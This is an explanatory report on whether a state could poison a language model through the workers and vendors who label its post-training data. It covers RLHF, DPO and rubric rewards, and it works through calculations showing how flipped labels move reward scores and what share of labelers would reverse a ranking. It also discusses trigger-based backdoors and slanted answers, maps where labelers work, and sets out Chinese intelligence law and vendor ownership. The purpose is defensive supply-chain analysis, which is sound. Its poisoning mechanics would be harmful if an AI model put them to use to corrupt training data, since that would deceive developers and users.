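# Could a government change an AI model through the workers who label its training data?

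## How human labels train a language model

Data labeling for language models is paid work in which people write example answers or judge a model's answers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use this work to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. They buy much of it from vendors, which are outside companies that recruit and manage labelers in many countries. A government with power over some of those labelers might therefore be able to change a model without its own engineers working on it. How plausible this is depends first on where a labeler's work enters the training and what effect one false answer has there.

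The first stage of training, pre-training, does not use labelers. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to one with several more. The next stage, post-training, uses labelers' work to turn the model into an assistant.

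### What labelers produce

A demonstration is a prompt together with a good answer that a person wrote. For example, if the prompt is "What do statins do?", a labeler, perhaps a pharmacist, writes the explanation a good assistant would give. The developer then trains the model to reproduce that explanation by the same next-word prediction as before. The model learns everything about the answer, including its tone, omissions and mistakes.

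To give a preference label, a labeler records which of the model's two answers to a prompt is better, which takes less effort than writing an answer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies had published about six families of models, describes this step as relying heavily on such contrasts between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers use them to train toward aims like helpfulness and the refusal of illegal requests. A bare preference label includes no reasons, so a deliberately false one, taken alone, looks the same as an honest choice by someone with odd taste.

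Labelers with professional training increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for judging an answer. A computer can test a program by running it or check the final number in a calculation, but it has no such test for a legal memo. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the spread of rubrics to this lack of automatic tests in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. An expert writes the rubric, and an automatic grader, usually another language model, applies it to as many answers as the developer likes. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. An invented rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding unexplained medical terms. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6 of 9 points, a score of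 0.67.

One false criterion affects training more widely than one false preference label, because the label covers a single pair of answers while the criterion affects the score of every answer the model produces to that prompt during training. But the criterion is written in plain language, so a reviewer can read it and object. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a poor rubric can mislead the reward model, the part of the training system that turns judgments into scores.

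### The reward model and a flipped label

Training needs scores for millions of answers that no labeler will ever see. To get them from preference labels, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. One rule ties these numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

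The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, and A really is better. These scores give a probability of 0.73 that a labeler prefers A. An honest labeler picks A. Training then computes an error of −ln(0.73) = 0.31 and reduces it by raising A's score and lowering B's, each in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the labeler picking B. With a step size of 1, far larger than any real one, A's score rises to 2.27 and B's falls to 0.73, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A rises to 0.82.

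If the labeler records B instead, the error is −ln(0.27) = 1.31, and each score shifts by 0.73 in the wrong direction, so r(A) falls to 1.27 and r(B) rises to 1.73. B now scores higher, and the predicted preference for A is 39%. The false label moves the scores 2.7 times as far as the honest one would have. This factor is e raised to the gap between the original scores, so a false label has a larger effect when it contradicts the reward model's prediction more strongly.

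In practice a single label changes the scores by a tiny fraction of this amount, and honest labels counteract it. When many people compare the same two answers, training moves the gap between the scores to the point where the predicted probability that A is preferred equals the share of labels for A. If honest labelers prefer A 73% of the time and a tenth of the workforce always chooses B, that share drops to 66% and the gap drops from 1.0 to 0.65. B scores higher than A once about 32% of the workforce does this, and that threshold rises toward half as honest labelers agree more often that A is better. But a reward model uses one network to score every answer, so a label about one answer also changes the scores of similar answers, and on a subject that few comparisons cover, there are few honest labels to counteract it.

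### From scores to behavior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer repeatedly has the language model answer a large number of prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, grows as the model moves away from its starting version. Without it, training drifts toward strange answers that score well but are no good. If training reached the optimum, the probability of each answer would be proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. For two answers that were equally likely at the start, and with β at 1, the scores after the honest label above would make A 4.7 times as frequent as B, while those after the flipped label would make B 1.6 times as frequent as A. Labelers influence the language model only through the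 reward model, which also scores answers to prompts that no labeler saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It keeps the sigmoid rule but replaces the score of an answer with β × ln(p_new / p_start). Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and p_start is the probability that an unchanged copy of the starting model gives it. A label for A over B therefore trains the language model itself to make the text of A more likely, relative to the starting copy, and the text of B less likely. A flipped label does the reverse. DPO is simpler and needs less computation because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, but the developer has no separate reward model to examine for damage.

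Training on rubric scores usually works like RLHF, with the grader in place of the reward model. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. A slanted criterion has an effect only if the answers differ on it, because a criterion that all or none of them meet doesn't change their ranking.

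### How much of the feedback still comes from people

Automatic feedback has replaced much of this work. Chalkidis describes a steady move toward data that models generate. A developer writes down its objectives, prompts a model to follow them, and trains on the contrast between the resulting answers and ordinary ones, with no labeler choosing between the two. Developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, in much the same way, without examples of reasoning from people. Chalkidis gives no overall figure for human labels, and he found that companies' recent documents disclose too little about how they collect human feedback for an outsider to work out the share.

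Rubric writing is already partly automated too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for medical and scientific questions, because few human-written rubrics were available. The models worked from reference answers already in the datasets, and people influenced the rubrics only through those answers. Each criterion was given a label, ranging from "essential" to "pitfall", and the scores were used directly as the training reward.

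Rubrics written by experts cost much more. Chen and colleagues describe HealthBench, a medical test set for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about 185 per physician, covering 5,000 conversations. They also report a cheaper arrangement in which a model drafts the rubric, experts correct it once and automatic judges apply it at scale. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a related method for document search in financial services. Specialists have too little time to give feedback throughout a training run, so the method turns a small, fixed amount of their judgment into a reward for the whole run and combines it with automatic measures of search quality.

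People now provide a smaller share of the feedback, but spending on them has not shrunk. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts each leading developer's spending on data companies at roughly $1 billion a year. Demand is now for people who can write rubrics and ideal answers in their own profession, invent prompts that current models fail, and review other labelers' work. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour on projects for Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A Mercor spokeswoman also told Mint's reporter that the company had caught contractors using AI to write their critiques.

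People make fewer of the routine comparisons, so a government probably has fewer to falsify. But each reference answer or rubric that an expert still writes affects more of the training, so falsifying one would probably have a larger effect.

### Who sees what between developer and labeler

The developer decides which behavior it wants, writes or approves the instructions, receives the finished data and may filter out some of it before training. It can recruit labelers itself, but for large projects it commonly uses a vendor, which finds the people, pays them and checks their work. Hovde stresses that vendors work closely with developers during training and help build the systems that deliver the data, and that they can learn a lot this way about the models and the abilities a developer is trying to improve.

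There may be another layer between the vendor and the labeler. Some vendors recruit under a second brand, as Scale AI does with its platform Outlier, and a vendor can also pass work on to a smaller firm. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the platforms as labor middlemen and follows applicants through a common first step, a video interview with an AI avatar. With each added layer, the developer relies on one more company to know who is actually doing the labeling.

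Labelers see the least of the process. They get a task, instructions, a time limit and a rate of pay, usually under a project codename and without the client's name. In a customer story about Mercor, the messaging company Slack explains that each client project runs in its own workspace, where Mercor's systems pick the experts and grant access to channels by role, expertise and history. A labeler acting on a government's orders may therefore not know whose model the work will train, cannot count on getting the tasks the government cares about, and cannot easily tell how many others will judge the same answers. A manager at the vendor knows most of this and may be able to decide who gets which task. The developer has the data but may know the labelers only by account number, unless the contract provides for more.

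### What a government would be trying to do

The question is whether a state could direct labelers, or a vendor, to produce false or slanted work so that the trained model behaves as the state wants. Foreign influence in general is a broader concern. Hovde worries as much about investors buying access to valuable datasets and trade secrets, and about American vendors losing the labeling market to foreign competitors. She presents poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as the worst case of depending on vendors that a competitor controls.

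How hard this is depends heavily on what the state wants. It might want a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word or context. For example, a model could write sound code unless the request mentions a particular project name. The poisoned training examples have to link the trigger to the behavior, and ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger.

A government could instead try to give the model an open slant, so that it favors the government's account of, say, a disputed border or a massacre whenever anyone asks. Any journalist can find such a slant by asking the model about the subject, but each label behind it can pass for an honest opinion, and a narrow subject may involve few comparisons for the government to influence.

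A state might also want to make a rival's model worse overall. Hovde raises this possibility when she writes that competitors could slow or sabotage American progress. This looks like the least promising of these aims, because the false labels would have to outweigh honest ones on every subject and developers measure general quality all the time. Damaging a single skill would be easier and harder to spot.

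As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that a state had done any of this through labelers or a vendor, or had tried to. Hovde, writing about foreign influence over the labeling industry, cites no cases. That is only weak reassurance, because false labels resemble ordinary disagreement, developers publish little about who their labelers are, and a company that discovered such a scheme might well keep quiet about it. The available evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, from fraud and break-ins at vendors, and from calculations of how many labels and people a scheme would need.

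## Finding out who the labelers are and where they work

To judge which governments could reach its labelers, a developer first needs to list, for each training set, every vendor, every platform or subcontractor under it, and every country where the labelers worked. One list for the whole company is too coarse, because a vendor can staff two parts of the same project from different continents. Outsiders can find only a little of this information, from vendors' claims about themselves, surveys of workers, and the few datasets whose makers published labelers' locations.

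### The vendors and the size of their workforces

Vendors find labelers in two main ways. Platforms sign up contractors online who work from home and take tasks when there are any. Outsourcing firms, many of which also run call centers, employ staff who often work in an office under supervisors. These firms know who sat at each desk, but a platform may know only that someone logged in to an account.

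Mercor is a platform that recruits professionals for part-time or temporary work. Published figures for its workforce measure different things, and all appear to come from the company. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats the company's claim of more than five million experts in its network. Mint reported that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report, Mercor now pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day, or about $133 each. The network Mercor claims is therefore more than 160 times the number of contractors it pays each day.

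A buyer can't learn from any of these numbers how many people worked on its own data. The size of a single project is a more useful guide. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a project that teaches a model social work. One team writes assignments based on invented cases, another reviews the model's answers, and another adds further information. A school social worker in Tampa who writes assignments thought that hundreds of people were on the project, 40 of them in her team.

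Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, Mercor works for Meta, according to El Cronista. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its clients also include developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies, and that the AI labs and the other businesses draw on the same expert network. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two unnamed people who say Mercor plans an office in Asia and is looking for clients there, including Chinese model developers. The same labeler could work for several competing developers within a year, and a government that recruited her could reach all of them through her. The contractors in these press accounts live in Tampa, San Francisco and Houston, but that may only reflect where American reporters look for people to interview.

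Scale AI recruits through the platforms Remotasks and Outlier. The best public record of its workforce on a language-model project comes from Nvidia, which hired Scale AI to label three of the four parts of a preference dataset. Nvidia gave the fourth part, in languages other than English, to the translation company Translated.

Appen, TELUS Digital, Toloka and Clickworker also offer tasks online. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) counted 11 major platforms among the workers it surveyed, including these four and Remotasks, and some respondents added Outlier. The most used was UHRS, Microsoft's system for small AI tasks, which 385 respondents had worked on. Workers join UHRS through Clickworker, Appen or a firm called OneForma rather than directly through Microsoft, and these firms handle registration, payment and support.

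Sama, an outsourcing firm headquartered in San Francisco, has a large workforce in Kenya. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Time* investigation that found Sama paid Kenyans under $2 an hour to classify disturbing content for ChatGPT's systems. Sama's staff also moderated posts for Facebook. For other vendors, the paper relies on the companies' own websites, according to which Sigma AI has 25,000 people and works for Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and Hugo has 3,800 and works for Google.

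Surge AI, Turing and iMerit sell the same kinds of work, and a large developer's inventory should check for them by name.

### Two datasets with published locations

The most detailed public example is Nvidia's dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 40,476 comparisons, each consisting of a conversation and two possible answers, which Nvidia released for anyone to train a reward model on. Three to five labelers independently judged each comparison on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The team averaged the three judgments that agreed most closely, or dropped the comparison if even those were far apart.

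More than 6,400 people took part. Three to five of them labeled each comparison, which works out to an average of 19 to 32 released comparisons per person, plus some that the team discarded. Piecework is rarely spread evenly, so a few people probably did far more.

The table gives the share of labelers in selected countries for each part of the dataset.

| | General | Science and technology | Code | Multilingual |
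|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Translated |
| Comparisons | 18,638 | 4,918 | 8,857 | 8,063 |
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% | none |
| Palestinian territories | none | none | 4.7% | none |
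| Mainland China | none | none | none | 12.9% |
| South Korea | under 0.05% | none | under 0.05% | 7.1% |
| Taiwan | none | none | under 0.05% | 6.0% |

About 85% of the people on the general part lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. On the code part, 36% lived in those three countries, and about as many lived in India or Egypt. A buyer who asked Scale AI only where its labelers lived, without asking about each part, would miss this difference.

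These are shares of people, and a country's share of the labels could be quite different. The multilingual column also combines 13 languages, which hides each country's share of the work in a single language. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the multilingual comparisons. If the labelers in mainland China judged only Chinese text, and everyone on the multilingual part did the same amount of work, they supplied about 43% of the judgments on Chinese (12.9 divided by 30.2). On the same assumptions, people in South Korea supplied about two thirds of the judgments on Korean. The 12.9% figure for mainland China, the most exposed country in the column, therefore greatly understates its share of the judgments a government would care about.

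A labeler's country of work is the easiest thing to record, but it doesn't settle which government has leverage over them. Russian makes up 6.0% of the multilingual comparisons, yet the published list of countries has no entry for Russia. Ukraine, Moldova, Lithuania and Tajikistan, where many people speak Russian, together account for 1.2% of the labelers. Most of the people who judged Russian answers probably lived in countries where it is a minority language, and some may well be Russian citizens with family in Russia.

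The list also contains errors. It has 77 countries and regions, but the United Kingdom and Greece each appear twice under different codes (the table above adds up the two British entries), and the codes CB and HG don't belong to any country in the international standard. The irregular codes appear only among the multilingual labelers, so most likely Translated used its own codes in its records and nobody reconciled them. Small errors like these matter when someone filters the records for a particular country.

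The other, much smaller example is *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of how well AI agents operate a computer. The test's labels don't train a model directly, but the arrangement resembles that for specialist training data. A single vendor supplied all 25 annotators and reviewers, of whom 14 were from India, six from Nigeria, two each from Brazil and Pakistan, and one from Ethiopia.

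These 25 people produced 67,264 labels, about 2,700 each. For each task, one person spent 5 to 20 hours labeling every step an agent took. A reviewer labeled the same steps separately, and then the two compared notes. Two people decided each task's labels, while three to five labeled each comparison in Nvidia's preference data. More than half of the 25 lived in one country. It is hard to tell from the number of labels in a dataset how many people a government would need to reach.

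### Cheap work, expert work and the pull of language

Pay for labeling varies widely. The workers in Egypt earned an average of $1.22 an hour, or about $59 a month. Pidoux and colleagues got salary figures from 56 African data workers, mostly content moderators in Kenya, and 34 of them earned between $251 and $500 a month. The social worker in Tampa makes as much from 20 hours a week on Mercor as from 40 hours a week in her school job. The division of labor is usually summarized as general work in poor countries and expert work in rich ones.

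Nvidia's preference data doesn't fit that summary well. Scale AI set the lowest entry requirements for the general part, which had one of the highest shares of American labelers. The code part required experience as a software engineer, and at least half of its labelers lived outside the rich English-speaking countries. The labelers for the computer-use test all had at least a bachelor's degree and six months of experience with similar work, and none of them lived in a rich country.

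The knowledge a task requires explains these patterns better than its difficulty does. Programming languages are the same everywhere, so a vendor can hire engineers wherever wages are lowest. In the Egyptian survey, 60% of respondents had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. But much professional knowledge is tied to a place. The social worker's assignments included the background report for a pupil who needs an individualized education plan, an American school document that a Kenyan colleague with the same degree would have no reason to know. The general comparisons were in English, and the labelers had to judge whether an answer was helpful and well put, which probably favors people who use English every day.

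Language further limits where a vendor can hire. Languages like Korean and Polish are each spoken mostly in one country, so a vendor that needs many fluent speakers can do little to spread the work across countries. A project that needs cardiologists who write Korean may have only a few dozen people to choose from, nearly all of whom answer to the same government and licensing body, and many of whom know each other. The vendor could recruit Korean doctors abroad, but there are few of them and they cost more.

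A vendor's average exposure is of little use to a buyer, because the training data a government is most likely to care about, such as answers in its own language about its own history, is also the data its residents are most likely to label.

### Where the map goes wrong

Few researchers have tried to map this workforce independently, and the map of Africa by Pidoux and colleagues shows how hard it is. Academics, an NGO and a union of content moderators worked on it for seven months. They started from companies where union members had worked, and combined what the members knew with information from the companies' websites. They found 17 firms. Ten were active in Africa, in 43 of its 55 countries. Six of the 17 had their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe.

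The study has large gaps, several of which the researchers acknowledge. It mainly covers East and West Africa. Of the 81 people who answered the questionnaire, 78 were content moderators and only three did only data labeling, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. Some respondents named Remotasks and Upwork as employers, but neither is on the study's map. The firm sizes are also unreliable. Africashore is listed with 3,047,956 employees, more than any private company in the world, and the 410,000 given for Teleperformance Nigeria is probably its parent's worldwide figure. The study is good evidence that data work reaches most of Africa, but it can't show how many Africans label data for language models, or for whom.

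Labelers are hard to find partly because the companies that employ them are hard to recognize. Members of the union said that outsourcing firms sometimes describe their business only as call center services, and that a person whose contract says "customer service representative" may spend the day labeling data. Firms also change their names, and some vendors, such as Toloka and Sigma AI, have no office to find because they hire Africans remotely. Workers could correct the record, but 42 of the 63 who reported problems with the job mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

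Subcontracting also hides labelers from the developer, because each company in the chain keeps its own records. If the developer asks its vendor where the labelers are, the vendor may answer honestly from records that list its subcontractor but not the subcontractor's workers.

The inventory also goes out of date quickly. A list of countries that was accurate when a developer signed the contract may be wrong by the time the last labels arrive. Of the African workers who reported the length of their contract, two thirds had contracts of a year or less, and nearly a quarter had contracts of under three months. While two of the union's members were moderating for Facebook, their project moved from Sama to a competitor, Majorel. The Egyptian workers had mostly spent less than seven months on each platform, and they moved easily from one to another.

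Public documentation rarely supplies the missing information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 academic papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. For nine in ten tasks, the papers described how the researchers had recruited labelers, but they gave the labelers' proficiency in the language for only 24.0% of tasks and any account of their training for only 18.7%. For the 72 tasks that the team checked by hand, papers gave the labelers' nation of origin too rarely to produce stable statistics. Academics have more reason to publish such details than companies do, so companies probably disclose even less.

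Even a complete list may give the wrong country for some people, because platforms often learn a worker's location at sign-up, when the worker has a reason to misstate it. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. People can also buy or rent someone else's account from a better-paid country. Payment records can be wrong too, since 120 of the Egyptian respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money. A vendor that relied on the destination of its payments would have placed some of them in the wrong country.

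### What a buyer should ask for

A vendor can answer almost all of the following questions without naming any labelers to the developer, as long as each labeler keeps the same account number across projects. The developer should ask them separately for each training set, and for each language and specialty within it.

| Ask for | Why the usual answer falls short |
|---|---|
| Every company between the buyer and the labeler, with its brand names and the dates it worked on the data | Vendors tend to name only their direct subcontractors, and firms change names |
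| The number of people who worked on this dataset | Vendors advertise the size of their network, which may be a hundred times larger than the daily workforce |
| The country in which each person worked, as a share of people and as a share of labels | A country with 5% of the people may supply far more of the labels |
| How the vendor established each location, and when it last checked | An address from sign-up may be years old or belong to someone else |
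| Citizenship or other close ties to a country, where the law allows the vendor to collect them | Someone who judges answers in Russian may live in Serbia or the United States |
| The number of labels from each account, and the share from the ten busiest | An average of 25 labels per person can hide someone who did thousands |
| The number of independent judgments on each item, and how often they all came from one country | Three labelers in the same office may not be independent |
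| The number of qualified people in the pool for each language and specialty | The buyer can't see from the finished data that only 12 people could have done the work |
| The location and employer of reviewers, project managers and anyone else who can assign tasks or change labels | Lists of labelers usually leave them out, although they affect more of the data |
| Which other clients the same people work for, at least by type | The vendor may use one pool for competing developers |
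| Notice before a new subcontractor or country joins the project | The inventory describes only the day on which the vendor drew it up |

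## Governments with authority over workers or ownership of vendors

A government that wants to change labels can start with the powers it holds openly. It can give orders to companies and people on its territory, and it can buy a vendor, finance one, or become such a large customer that the vendor depends on its business. The evidence on these routes comes from laws, government plans, company announcements and press reports, which show who could give such an order and whom it would bind.

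### What Chinese law lets the state demand

China has both a law on assisting the intelligence services and a state plan for the labeling industry. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organization and citizen to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The intelligence agencies may require that help under Article 14 and may entrust work to people and organizations under Article 12. Anyone who obstructs them risks discipline at work, up to 15 days' detention, or criminal prosecution. The state promises to compensate people and companies that lose property because they helped.

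It is less clear that this covers false labels. Article 11 defines the agencies' task as gathering and processing information about foreign or foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security. On a plain reading, that does not include slanting an American company's training data. The agencies must also stay within their powers and respect people's legitimate rights, and Article 27 lets anyone report or sue them for abuses. But Article 10 allows them to use the "necessary" methods at home and abroad, and the law's purposes include protecting state power and sovereignty, so an official who wanted a legal basis could probably find one.

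Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national research center on China, gives little weight to the legal limits because the courts are part of the party-state, which makes it hard for companies and individuals to refuse a request. She attributes this to power and custom and thinks the law mostly confirmed what the agencies already did. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, sees a bigger change, from defensive duties to offensive ones, and calls the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a buyer of labels. If Carlsson is right, the state could have given such an order before 2017 and could still give one if the law were repealed.

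A vendor's foreign nationality gives limited protection. Carlsson reads the duty as binding Chinese citizens wherever they live and every organization in China, including the branches of foreign companies but not their parent companies abroad. A Chinese parent company can pass an order on to its subsidiaries in other countries. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that the law may force Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist. Carlsson adds that the agencies can press non-citizens who have family or property in China.

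China's espionage law may slant labels even if no official gives an order. Rules from 2017 for applying the Counter-Espionage Law treat distorting facts, or spreading information that could harm state security, as an offense related to espionage. Carlsson notes that officials and state media have put foreign accounts of China's territorial claims and human rights abuses in this category. A labeler in China who works under an account in her own name, and has to choose between a frank answer about Xinjiang and an evasive one, therefore has a reason to prefer the evasive answer even if nobody has spoken to her about it. If she chose it, the developer would get slanted data from someone who belongs to no coalition.

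The same laws make it harder to check a vendor. The Counter-Espionage Law already protected state secrets, and its 2023 revision extended that protection to any documents or data that bear on national security, without defining "national security". Carlsson warns that rules like this can deter companies from doing thorough background checks in China. An auditor who asked a labeling office whether the security services had given it instructions would be asking for information its staff must keep secret.

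Other countries with many labelers seem to have narrower legal powers. Two of them, India and Egypt, together supplied over a third of the labelers on the code part of Nvidia's preference data. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act requires whoever runs a computer system to help agencies intercept or decrypt information, with up to seven years in prison for refusing. Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law requires service providers to give the national security agencies technical facilities on request. Both laws concern access to information and provide no obvious basis for ordering someone to write false answers. But Carlsson's point about custom probably applies outside China too, since any vendor depends on local tax offices, permits and police.

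### A labeling industry built by the state

The NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) set out China's plan for the data-labeling industry. The NDRC, China's economic planning body, issued the document with the finance ministry, the labor ministry and the National Data Administration. The agencies want the industry to grow by more than 20% a year through 2027, with subsidies, tax relief, vouchers for computing power and "bases" where labeling firms gather. They also want closer monitoring of the industry and a national pool of certified labelers. In item 9 they encourage Chinese firms to take on labeling work from abroad.

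The plan brings labeling firms into regular contact with officials and gives them favorable treatment they could lose. Nothing in it concerns changing foreign models, though, and most of it would fit any industry a government wants to grow. In June 2025 Ontime Data, a labeling firm backed by the carmaker GAC, opened a base in Datong under an agreement with the city's data bureau, according to Gasgoo's *GAC-backed ONTIME DATA inaugurates data annotation base in Datong city* (2025). Friday Harbor (2026) describes labeling work moving into industrial parks and training centers in smaller cities, where many workers are recent graduates or vocational school students.

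China's data-labeling pilot program began with seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). In August 2026 the National Data Administration announced 32 more, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) would go further by certifying and registering industry experts who label data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These experts write the rubrics and reference answers that have the widest effect on a model. With such a register, a government could identify, say, the cardiologists who do this work without asking a vendor.

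### Whether Western developers buy labels from China

At least one American developer, Nvidia, has used labelers in mainland China. They probably made a large share of the Chinese-language judgments in its preference data, but none of the judgments in the three parts that Scale AI labeled. On this evidence, the Chinese government has its best access to Chinese-language data, where it also has the strongest interest in what a model says about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

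Sapien, a vendor founded in Canada, is weaker evidence. Hovde cites it as a North American vendor that employs labelers around the world, "particularly in China," and relies on a report for the American broadcaster NPR, *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data* (Feng and Cao, 2025). The reporters found about 60 employees labeling maps of Chinese streets for a self-driving program. Sapien's founder told them that data for models trained in China must be processed there and cannot leave. Hovde also notes that American vendors' operations in China mainly serve Chinese customers. Most of the known labeling there therefore feeds Chinese models and poses no direct risk to Western developers.

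Sapien's work in China also goes beyond street maps. In a company profile, Sapien describes how its first employee there, a mathematician, trains models to reason through high school problems step by step. Language model developers buy this sort of data, but the profile does not name a client. A developer that uses Sapien should ask whether that team worked on any of its data.

China's rules on exporting data may help the government learn which foreign companies buy labeling work. Feng and Cao report that regulators must approve bulk exports of data. If finished labels fall under the rule, an application for approval could give officials the foreign customer's name and a description of the work. Officials could then learn which company's model the labels are for, which labelers usually cannot find out.

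### Owners and large customers

Toloka, a labeling platform registered in Amsterdam, began inside Yandex, the Russian search company. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian holdings in 2024, after Nasdaq had suspended its shares. The parent kept Toloka and now operates as Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Until the sale, Toloka belonged to a group whose main business was within reach of the Russian government. American sanctions on investment in Russia would also have made it hard for Americans to invest in Toloka before the sale, according to Pakistan Today's *Amazon's Bezos leads new investment in AI data company Toloka*.

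On May 7, 2025, Nebius (2025) announced an investment in Toloka led by Bezos Expeditions, which manages Jeff Bezos's investments. Nebius kept a "significant majority economic stake" but gave up majority voting control. Mikhail Parakhin, the chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify, became executive chairman, and Nebius's founder, Arkady Volozh, took a board seat. Toloka's customers at the time included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

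The holder of most of Toloka's economic value no longer has most of the votes, so a list of shareholdings alone would mislead a buyer about who controls it. A buyer also needs to check who owned the vendor when the data was labeled, because a developer that trained on Toloka's labels from both 2023 and 2026 has data from before and after the break with Russia. The sale didn't move the labelers, so any government with authority over them in 2023 still had it afterwards.

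In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose major customers had until recently included OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hovde reports that some customers then questioned Scale's neutrality and looked for other vendors. They worried mainly that Meta would learn their secrets, because Scale could see what they were trying to teach their models. They did not suspect Meta of altering their data, which would have been a far bolder step. The episode is still good evidence that developers treat a vendor's owner as a risk, and that a stake just short of half is enough to alarm them.

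A stake held through an investment fund might cause less alarm, because customers may never connect it with a government. Hovde similarly argues that one foreign investment can look harmless even when all of them together show an attempt to dominate the supply of some kind of data.

Some executives at Scale also saw a customer, TikTok, as a risk. *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation by Jeans and Cai, describes a pilot project worth less than $1 million in the fall of 2022. The executives objected because they feared Scale would lose government contracts if it worked for TikTok. The chief executive, Alexandr Wang, pushed the deal through anyway, but Scale ended discussions within a month, after Forbes reported that TikTok's parent company had planned to track American citizens.

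A customer has less power than an owner over other customers' data because it cannot appoint the vendor's managers or assign their tasks. It can threaten to take its business elsewhere, which would matter little if it spent $1 million but a great deal if it supplied a third of the vendor's revenue. Mercor has reportedly sought customers among Chinese model developers, but only its accounts could show whether any of them had become that important.

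### Testing the case against foreign-controlled vendors

Hovde worries most that American developers could come to rely on vendors that a competitor controls. The competitor would then learn far more about American models than Americans would learn about its own. It could also withhold datasets, which would leave American models with blind spots, or in the worst case poison the datasets. She expects the danger to grow because successful vendors use their data and partnerships to win more of both. She considers foreign vendors safe to use as long as they gain more from a good reputation than from delivering bad data at a government's request, and the United States does not depend on one foreign source for a critical type of data.

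Her condition about reputation is sensible, and commercial evidence suggests that most vendors meet it. Developers moved away from Scale over a change of shareholder, so they would almost certainly drop a vendor caught delivering false labels for a government, and its other customers would leave too. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that the 2017 law itself led foreign targets to scrutinize Chinese citizens and companies more closely. If a vendor were caught working for Beijing, that would also damage Beijing's plan to win labeling business from abroad.

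But the argument assumes that whoever bears the loss also makes the decision. The vendor's owners would lose their customers, while the order would come from a security service that loses nothing when a labeling firm fails. The intelligence law even promises compensation. A government could also bypass the owners and pressure one employee who fears detention more than she values the firm's reputation. Hovde's test therefore works best for a vendor that might knowingly sell its cooperation, and is of little use for a company whose staff can be forced.

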